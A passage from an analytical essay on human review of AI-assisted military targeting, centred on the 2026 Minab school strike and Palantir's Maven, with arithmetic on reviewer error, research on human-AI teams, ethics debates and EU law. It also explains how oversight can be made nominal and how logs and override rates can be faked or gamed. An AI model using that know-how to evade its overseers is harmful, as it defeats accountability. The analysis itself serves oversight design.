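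Staff planned these strikes with the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. It ran partly on Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Guardian as reporting that Maven also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. These functions are all decision support, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mostly does not cover.

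It is not established that AI chose the 1,000 targets that American forces struck. The Washington Post's sources said Maven suggested hundreds of targets, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades, so old lists probably supplied many of the targets. Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview cited by Amnesty International USA that he didn't know if or how the company's software had been used to select targets.

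The military says that people made the decisions. In a statement to Bloomberg that NDTV republished, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets". No public evidence contradicts this, if "select" means making the final choice.

### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles destroyed it during school hours. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, puts the death toll between 157 and 168. Airwars has identified 123 of the dead as children, all 13 or younger.

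The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post show that it had been walled off since 2015 and had its own entrances by early 2016. By 2017 there was an outdoor play area. The target database still listed the site as military.

A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets didn't know the building was a school. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

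The most detailed account of the Pentagon's internal investigation comes from anonymous officials who worked on it and spoke to Bloomberg reporters. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that staff entered the site into Maven with its outdated classification, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in past conflicts, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The White House's demand for an overwhelming opening assault left even less time to finalise targets.

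The officials also described cuts to the teams that help commanders avoid killing civilians. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed Minab. Such reviews weren't mandatory, but they had become routine. The officials couldn't say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

This account doesn't establish who approved the school as a target, a decision that officers at three-star level or above normally make, or how long anyone spent looking at that entry.

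The Pentagon had not published its report by 4 December, although officials had described it as nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to hold it until after the elections. President Trump has said that he doesn't think the United States was responsible. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding.

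### Did AI play a part at Minab?

An early account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the error came from target lists that humans had compiled and from analysts who missed changes in satellite images. By common practice, human reviewers would also have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

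The investigators' account from September is compatible with most of this. They also trace the error to old human intelligence, but they add that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It's unclear where that expectation came from. A Palantir spokesperson, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said that the company isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake.

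On the available evidence, AI probably didn't create the error. Maven appears to have passed it on by recommending the site, and may have made people less likely to look for it. If the investigators are right, staff made an error of omission, much like the students in the flight simulator. The software also made it possible to prepare a very long list quickly, although commanders chose its length.

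This conclusion could change when the full report comes out. The investigators are anonymous, and each institution involved has an interest in who is blamed. Albergotti's sources were partly describing what normally happens, not what happened in this case.

Both accounts suggest that software could have helped. The Los Angeles Times reported that after the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

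### How many reviewers would it take?

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If one person spends 30 minutes reviewing each target, the reviews take 500 hours, so about 21 people would have to be reviewing at all times. With eight-hour shifts and no breaks, that means 63 people. If two people had to review each target independently, it would take 125.

We don't know how many people reviewed the first day's targets or how long they took, because no source gives the staffing. Several people could have worked at once, and they could have started well before the war, so we can't conclude that each target got 86 seconds of attention.

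Reviewing fixed sites is manageable if the work starts early. Three people working full time could do 500 hours of review in about a month. Some targets came too late for that. The Washington Post reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack. The estimate also assumes half an hour per site, which would have been enough to compare old and new satellite images of the school, but a complicated site might need days.

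If Central Command's civilian-harm team had spent half an hour on each of the 1,000 targets, ten people would have finished in just over six working days, while the one member left after the staff cuts would have needed about three months.

### What separated review from approval

A person formally approved the attack in most of these cases, so approval alone doesn't show whether the review was good. The table lists other ways the cases differed. The Lavender row is based on the officers' account, which is disputed.

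| Case | What the machine reported | Time available | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A civilian aircraft, climbing (correct) | About 7 minutes from take-off | Believed it was a fighter and fired |
| Patriot and the Tornado | An anti-radiation missile (wrong) | About a minute | Approved the launch |
| Patriot and the F-18 | A ballistic missile (wrong) | Unclear | Readied the launchers, and the system fired |
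| Lavender | A suspected militant (allegedly wrong in 10% of cases) | About 20 seconds | Approved the strike |
| Minab | A military site (wrong, from an old database entry) | At least a day, by common practice | Approved the strike |

Time made less difference than one might expect. The people who approved the Minab strike probably had more time than everyone else in the table combined, and they still missed a school that had been visible in satellite images for years. Extra time helps only if people use it to check evidence that the machine's answer doesn't depend on.

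The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent evidence to check their radar's classification against. The aircraft's transponder was silent, and the crew's communications equipment hadn't arrived. At Minab there was plenty of evidence, but it didn't reach the people making the decision. By contrast, the American officers who dismissed the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had contacted the radar and satellite stations themselves.

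Good evidence isn't enough either. The Vincennes crew had it on their consoles, but they seem to have decided early what the aircraft was and interpreted later information in light of that. Assigning one person to argue that the aircraft was an airliner might have helped. The Cove suggests a similar check for AI-assisted strikes, in which a legal officer would ask whether the commander could identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI.

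The consequences of saying no also matter, and a reviewer who can postpone a target with little military harm should need much less doubt before doing so. The Patriot crew thought a missile was coming at them, so waiting for more information seemed likely to get them killed. Nobody faced that choice at Minab, where the target was a building that could not move. A commander could have removed it from a list of 1,000 and struck it a day later with very little military disadvantage.

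Somebody has to know that checking the intelligence is their job. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". Palantir also says that checking the intelligence isn't its responsibility. Yet some staff in that chain of command apparently thought Maven was checking it.

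## Should a person still decide where the machine decides better?

The crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe their computer. If machines keep improving, cases like that will become more common, and they raise a harder objection to human judgment requirements than careless reviewers do. The objection runs as follows:

1. A narrow system makes fewer errors at its task than the people who check it.
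2. Someone who always accepts its output doesn't change the results.
3. Someone who sometimes overrides it will usually be wrong to do so, which makes the results worse.
4. Everyone who checks the system does one or the other.

A rule that a person must check each output is therefore either nominal or harmful.

Premise 4 is true by definition. Premise 2 is also true, but only of people who would accept even a wrong output.

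Premise 3 is weaker because it doesn't follow from premise 1. A person can be worse than the machine overall but still right in the few cases where they overrule it. For example, an operator who recognises rocket launchers less reliably than the software might refuse a target only when children are visible in the video. With only two options, overruling the machine improves accuracy if the person is right in more than half of those cases.

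### How good does the machine have to be?

The attentive reviewer from the earlier example catches 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct outputs. That reviewer was useful when the machine was wrong 10% of the time. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, the same formula gives an error rate after review of:

0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0238, or about 2.4%

Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a human reviewer corrects 60 of them but introduces 198 new ones. Review has then more than doubled the errors, from 100 to 238. Review increases the total whenever the machine's error rate is below *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of machine errors the reviewer corrects (60% here) and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong (2% here). For this reviewer, the threshold is about 3.2%.

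That total counts every error equally. If a missed machine error instead does *k* times as much harm as a wrongly blocked action, review reduces total harm when *ked* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With these figures, *k* must be above about 3.3. The table shows how the calculation changes as the machine improves and the reviewer stays the same.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review | Share of overrides that are right | Review pays if *k* is above |
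|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 77% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 2.4% | 23% | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 3% | 33 |

Planned air strikes easily meet the 3.3 threshold, since most people would think that bombing a school is much more than 3.3 times as bad as leaving a warehouse standing for another day. A reviewer who can only veto strikes can't cause a wrongful one, so the errors the reviewer adds are all genuine targets left unstruck. At the 1% error rate, the reviewer cuts wrongful strikes from 100 to 40 in 10,000. The added errors may still lead to deaths, for instance if some of the targets are rocket launchers, but "harmful" in the dilemma then mostly means harmful to the attacker's own aims.

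In defence, by contrast, a reviewer who wrongly blocks an interception can let a ship with 300 people aboard be sunk, while a wrongful shot at a helicopter might kill ten. In that case *k* is about one-thirtieth (10/300), and review does much more harm than good.

The table probably overstates how well the reviewer performs, since people tend to check a reliable machine less carefully. If this reviewer came to trust the machine because of its good record and caught only 20% of its errors, *k* would have to be nearly 10 at the 1% error rate. The calculation also leaves out the reviewer's time.

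### Do people and machines do better together?

The best evidence on premise 3 is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46).

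Vaccaro and colleagues describe a research team that used the same experimental design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When it was classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

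This supports premise 3 as a rule of thumb. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so the results are directly relevant to a rule that requires human approval. But the results varied a great deal, and many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including people may still be worthwhile where rare errors have severe consequences, if doing so reduces the number of those errors.

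Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the 2024 analysis with newer studies of generative AI and again found that combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Before then, the problem might have seemed to be fading, because the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. The 2026 figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also carried out the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

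In the follow-up, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, which suggests that dividing the work is better than having a person check everything. This is a correlation, though, and the studies may have differed in other ways. For a weapon, the software might identify vehicles while an officer decides whether destroying one is worth the risk to people nearby.

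People might also do better if they could learn from their mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People and AI together tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its output. The evidence is tentative, and none of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback.

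Soldiers would often get poor feedback on their targeting decisions. A soldier who approves a strike may later see what it hit and learn of a mistake, but one who refuses a target may never find out whether it was genuine.

### Better at what?

Premise 1 assumes somebody has measured the machine and the person on the task that matters. Testers can show software 10,000 pictures of vehicles and count its mistakes because they know which vehicles are launchers. But identifying a lawful target is only part of a decision to attack. The attack must also be proportionate, which means the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

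Whether to strike a launcher parked beside an apartment block depends on what the launcher could do tonight, whether another unit could destroy it more safely tomorrow, and how much danger to the residents the military advantage justifies. Nobody has a set of 10,000 such decisions with agreed answers to test a machine against, so it is unclear what a 1% error rate would mean.

Machines can still help with parts of this judgment, such as estimating how many residents are at home. Software that applies the same standard every time might also be fairer than commanders who disagree with each other, but someone has to choose the standard and reconsider it when the military situation changes. Where no civilians are present, as in the square of open sea, this part of the decision is easy, and the commander can make it in advance.

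Fog, an unfamiliar region or an enemy who disguises vehicles could also raise the machine's error rate from the measured 1% to 10%. The attentive reviewer adds about 1.4 percentage points of error in normal conditions but removes about 4.2 in these bad ones. A commander who weighs all errors equally and can't tell which conditions apply should therefore keep the reviewer if the chance of bad conditions is more than about one in four.

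That assumes people cope with unfamiliar conditions as well as with familiar ones. *Confirmation bias* cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2021) of three difficult tasks, in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data. People can't be much of a safeguard against surprises that also confuse them. Here too, independent information probably matters more than a second opinion based on the same data.

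### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure of a target. It doesn't get angry or want revenge. It could have better sensors and combine more information before firing. It also need not force new evidence to fit prior expectations, a human tendency that he thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster.

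Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

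These figures show that human judgment is a poor standard to aim for, but no comparable figures exist to show that machines would do better. Removing anger would remove only some causes of atrocities. A commander who wants to kill civilians could send robots to do it, and robots might be less likely than soldiers to refuse.

The argument about self-preservation is stronger. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was coming at them, and an unmanned battery could have waited. But this is a reason to take people out of danger, and an operator hundreds of miles away could still make the decision safely. Distance creates other problems, and Arkin himself worries that killing from far away becomes "numbed killing".

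Arkin's conclusion is more cautious than his opponents sometimes suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he expects machines to outperform soldiers in narrow situations, but "not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and thinks a human must always bear responsibility for its use. In a later published debate, he suggested limiting autonomous weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as guarding a perimeter. Even a machine that met his standard would require human judgment at activation, because a commander would have to decide whether the particular place and time were suitable.

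### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He asks whom we could fairly punish. The programmers couldn't predict what a system that learns from experience would choose. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but didn't control its choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it doesn't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

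He also doubts that human approval would solve the problem. A fighter pilot might decide to fire because software had labelled another aircraft hostile. If the label was wrong, the pilot's decision wouldn't settle who was responsible for the death, because the pilot had relied on the software.

The argument mainly concerns machines that form and revise their own goals. Sparrow accepts that ordinary "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A Phalanx picks its targets, but it follows rules that people wrote and can inspect, so it hardly creates this gap.

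The strongest reply comes from Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers, who he thinks are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller answer that we have no trouble blaming the adults who armed the children. It is negligent to give a weapon to a person or machine that isn't competent to use it.

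They then compare weapons to bridges. Regulators set how reliable a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because someone failed to do their part, that person is to blame, but if everyone did their part and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is. A weapon's reliability standard would include a limit on how often it attacks civilians, and some wrongful deaths could then be tragic without anyone being to blame.

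Simpson and Müller set two conditions for accepting an autonomous weapon. It must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The comparison has to cover the whole operation. If software cuts the share of wrongful strikes from 2% to 1% but lets an army hit 5,000 targets instead of 1,000, wrongful strikes rise from 20 to 50.

I find the comparison with bridges persuasive for narrow systems, but it makes human judgment at the approval stage more important. Somebody has to set the required reliability and verify that the weapon meets it. The American directive requires only "acceptable levels" of failure. Commanders then have to keep the weapon within the conditions in which testers verified its reliability. Wood (2024) likewise argues that in almost all cases some person will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy.

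Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a senior enough person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This guarantees that someone will answer for a wrongful death, and it might make that person more careful about deployment. But accepting blame doesn't give the person control over the weapon, so the arrangement works best when they also have the authority to keep it out of service.

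### Dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that never hit the wrong target. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a person must consider whether there is good reason to take a life, because a machine can't understand what that life is worth. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, objected on grounds of dignity that an algorithm reduces the people it kills to targets and leaves them nobody to ask for mercy.

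Sparrow came to hold a similar view. In *Robots and respect*, he conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged, but argued that such targeting would still fail to show the enemy proper respect.

The best reply is that accepted weapons have the same defect, since an artillery officer shelling a hillside can't hear appeals for mercy either. A response to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus also finds that some of the main ethical arguments fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones.

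A defender of the dignity argument could accept part of this and also object to some established weapons. Sparrow had already criticised anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. The defender would find it harder to explain why artillery is acceptable, unless choosing to shell a hillside counts as choosing to kill the soldiers on it. If it does, choosing where to send an autonomous weapon may also count as choosing to kill the people it attacks there.

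Many civilians would rather face a one-in-1,000 risk of death from a machine than a one-in-500 risk from a soldier who respected them. This preference doesn't refute the dignity argument, but anyone who makes that argument has to say how many extra deaths respect is worth. If the argument is right, the two-second approval is wrong too, because the operator has no time to consider anyone's life.

### Many identical errors

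A machine can make fewer errors than people on average but be more likely to make many at once. Suppose 100 gunners each have a 2% chance of misidentifying a new type of civilian drone. If their errors are independent, two will get it wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more will is below one in 10,000. If 100 copies of a program with a 1% chance of misidentifying the drone replace them, the average falls to one error. But the copies all make the same mistake, so there is a 1% chance of 100 errors at once.

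The reply is that people's errors aren't independent either. Gunners get the same training and the same faulty intelligence, and the two Patriot crews in 2003 worked with the same doctrine and software. A shared fault in a program is also easier to correct, because engineers can fix every copy once they know about it.

They have to find out in time, though, and a person can help with that without being better than the machine at identifying drones. If the 100 systems fire in groups of ten and someone checks the results in between, a shared mistake could mean losing ten drones instead of 100. That person looks for a pattern of failure and doesn't have to second-guess each shot. The method doesn't work when all the threats arrive together, so a commander would then have to rely on limits set beforehand or on different software in different units.

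### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person in a nominal role provides someone to hold responsible, but it can put the blame on a person who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it rather than the person.

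In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

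An attentive person could probably have braked, so the driver had some real control and it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do badly, and had removed a safeguard that didn't depend on her attention.

An operator who approves a strike every two seconds has a good excuse for missing the machine's errors. If the operator catches 10% of them, nine out of ten wrongful strikes the machine proposes will go ahead with the operator's name on the approval. An inquiry could easily stop at the operator and never reach the officer who set the pace or the officials who cut the staff. Nominal approval can therefore make it harder to hold the right people responsible than having no operator at all, because without an operator the inquiry would have to look at more senior people.

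### Which purposes survive?

Catching errors is the reason for human involvement that weakens most when the machine decides better. It still justifies reviewing individual actions when a missed error would be serious enough, or when conditions may have changed and the reviewer has independent information. But the required *k* grows about tenfold each time the machine's error rate falls by a factor of ten, so people will eventually do more good by watching for patterns of failure than by approving each action.

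The need to obey the law remains a reason for human judgment however accurate the weapon is, because the legal duties belong to people. Better machines may change what those duties require. Attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, so a commander who has a more discriminating weapon available may sometimes be obliged to use it. The commander still has to judge whether the attack is proportionate and whether the weapon's test results apply where it will be used.

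The need to hold someone responsible also remains even when the machine decides better, provided that responsibility falls on people who could have changed the outcome. These will increasingly be the officials who approve a system and the commanders who activate it, and less often the person at the console.

The demand that a moral agent make the decision doesn't depend on performance, so no improvement in accuracy could satisfy it. But that demand carries little weight for a gun that shoots down missiles. If the gun performs well enough, that is a reason to stop asking a sailor to approve each shot, though not to let the gun decide when to switch itself on.

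## How can anyone tell a real decision from a formality, and who can enforce the difference?

Some of the strictest rules in European data protection law apply only to decisions made entirely by computer. This gives companies a reason to have an employee approve the computer's result and then claim that a person decided. Regulators and judges have therefore had to work out when an employee's approval counts as a human decision.

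### The clerk who confirms everything

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic rejection of an online loan application. Companies may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

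Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators finished in February 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", such as by paying a clerk to click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result doesn't count. The operator who approves a strike every two seconds may have the authority but doesn't have time to consider the data.

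An Amsterdam appeal court used similar reasoning against Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. Uber had the burden of proving that the review was real, which is a sensible rule when one side holds all the records.

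The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

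By the same reasoning, if military officers strike nearly every target that software recommends, the recommendation is arguably the decision. But the Court didn't say how much reliance is too much, and a lender might follow a score closely because it has checked that the score is good. Article 22 also doesn't govern how armies choose targets, so it can only serve as a model.

### Two people for a face match

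The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to the design of machines. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems, such as those for policing or critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. This is one of its weaker provisions, because general warnings did little to help the students in the flight simulator.

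The provision on biometric identification is more concrete. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by matching a face on a camera to a watch list, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The system must also log who they were. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, if they consider it disproportionate.

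The EU has delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It may therefore require two people to confirm a face match before a border force detains someone, but it places no such duty on an army using similar software to find someone to kill.

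### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence shows they do badly. Because the rule reassures the public, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have had to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

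Officials' assurances that a human is always in the loop fit this description fairly well. Green argues that the promise of a reviewer affects whether an agency uses the algorithm at all. One could object that a reviewer who catches a third of the algorithm's errors is better than none, but that assumes the agency would use it anyway.

His alternative has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public, or its representatives, must then review and approve that justification before the agency can proceed. Open review is hard for weapons because enemies could read it too, although legislators with security clearances could do some of the reviewing. The first stage doesn't have this problem, because the armed forces can measure whether their reviewers catch errors without revealing to outsiders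 how the weapon works.

### Five tests

European law and the military cases suggest five things to check. Someone with access to the system can observe each of them, but each can mislead.

| Test | What an inspector would examine | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Logged review times, compared with the time trained people need to examine the same evidence | A reviewer can leave the screen open without reading it |
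| Independent information | Whether the reviewer had a source that could have contradicted the machine, and opened it | Two displays may draw on the same database |
| Planted errors | The share of deliberately false targets that the reviewer refuses | The false targets may be easier to spot than real mistakes |
| Power to refuse | Who has refused, what happened to them, and what the system does if nobody answers | Informal penalties leave no trace |
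| Records | What the machine reported, what the reviewer saw and decided, and the software's settings at the time | A reviewer can invent a reason afterwards |

Time is the easiest of these to measure, but it can only show that a review was too short, not that it was adequate. The people who approved the strike on the school at Minab probably had at least a day to review it.

Planted errors come closest to measuring control directly, though there is little evidence that they also keep reviewers alert. A small number is enough to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. Suppose an inspector slips 20 false targets into a month's work. The attentive reviewer from the earlier examples, who catches 60% of errors, would refuse 12 of them on average. The hurried reviewer, who catches 10%, would refuse two. If the pass mark is seven, each has less than a 1% chance of being misclassified. This assumes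 that the false targets resemble the machine's real mistakes. An obvious error, such as a hospital in the middle of the desert, would test very little. Old target entries that later turned out to be wrong would be better material.

The power to refuse is harder to test because commanders rarely forbid refusals outright, but they can make refusing tiresome. If approving a target takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation and a call to a superior, a tired operator will approve more targets. An inspector can count those steps. It also matters what the system does by default if the operator doesn't answer in time. A planned strike can lapse without much loss, whereas a missile defence system may have to fire.

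For a weapon that works too fast for anyone to approve each shot, the tests apply to the person who switches it on. An inspector can ask how long the captain spent setting the limits and whether the information about local air traffic came from a source other than the weapon's own radar. Trainers could plant errors in exercises, for instance by changing the simulated conditions so that automatic mode is no longer safe, and see whether the captain turns it off.

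### Why the override rate proves little

To show that their reviewers are doing something, organisations often report how many of the machine's outputs the reviewers reject. This is a poor test, as the following invented cases show. As before, the attentive reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs and the hurried one 0.5%.

| Reviewer | Machine's error rate | Outputs overridden | Machine's errors caught |
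|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 10% | 7.8% | 60% |
| Rejects outputs at random | 10% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Attentive | 1% | 2.6% | 60% |
| Hurried | 22% | 2.6% | 10% |

Someone who rejected outputs at random could have the same override rate as the attentive reviewer. The attentive reviewer's rate also falls by two-thirds when the machine improves, even though the reviewer is checking as carefully as before. An outsider couldn't tell from the drop whether the software had improved or the reviewers were paying less attention.

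The rate is also easy to manipulate. If a commander told reviewers to reject at least 5% of targets, they could reject the least important ones and approve the rest without looking.

The reviewers' approval rate becomes useful when combined with a separate estimate of how often the software is wrong. If testers have found that the software mislabels one target in ten, and reviewers approve 500 in a row, they have probably let about 50 mistakes through.

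### Why outsiders can't just look

All of these tests require access to the system and its logs, which foreign governments and aid groups don't have. They can't learn much by examining the weapon, because two drones with the same hardware can differ in a single software setting, so that one waits for an operator's approval and the other attacks by itself. A government could show inspectors a drone that waits for approval and change the setting after they left. Watching the weapon in use doesn't help much either, because a strike looks the same from the ground whether or not a person approved it.

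Even the company that made the software may not know whether a decision was real or a formality. In a case about Anthropic's AI model Claude, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Their treaty would require a person to control each engagement, and governments would keep evidence that one had. The main steps would be:

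1. For every engagement, the armed forces record the information the operator had and the commands the operator gave.
2. A computer turns the record into a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing anything in the record would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the record from the fingerprint.
3. The government gives the fingerprint to an international body and keeps the record secret.
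4. If a strike later looks suspicious, the body can ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint.

This is a clever answer to the problem of secrecy, because a government reveals nothing about most engagements but can't rewrite the records of any of them afterwards. Inspectors wouldn't need to open many records. If 50 of 1,000 engagements had no real human decision behind them, and the records showed it, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those 50 about 95% of the time.

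The fingerprint proves only that nobody has altered the record since sealing it. A government could seal a false record, or seal none for engagements it wanted to hide. Omitting a record is risky, because journalists, survivors or satellite images would reveal many of the strikes, and a known strike with no sealed record would itself be a violation. Faking a record is easier, particularly if the falsehood is small, such as crediting a person with an approval that software generated. Prompt sealing would help, since the forgers would have to finish before they knew which strikes would attract attention. A jammed drone couldn't send its fingerprint at once, but it could seal the record on board and send the fingerprint later if it survived. Loitering munitions usually don't survive, so the operator's station would have to keep the record.

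Governments would also dislike opening a record even once, because it could show an enemy how well a sensor works. Inspectors might accept a blurred image or only the timings, though either would be weaker evidence.

If they did open it, a genuine record could settle unresolved disputes. The intelligence officers and the Israeli military disagree about how long people spent checking Lavender's targets, and sealed logs would contain the answer. An inspector could apply at least three of the five tests to the logs, though they wouldn't show what the reviewer was thinking. The proposal assumes a treaty that doesn't exist, and the two-year Geneva mandate of November 2026 doesn't guarantee one. A single country could still adopt the method and deposit the fingerprints with its own legislature or courts.

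### Internal review

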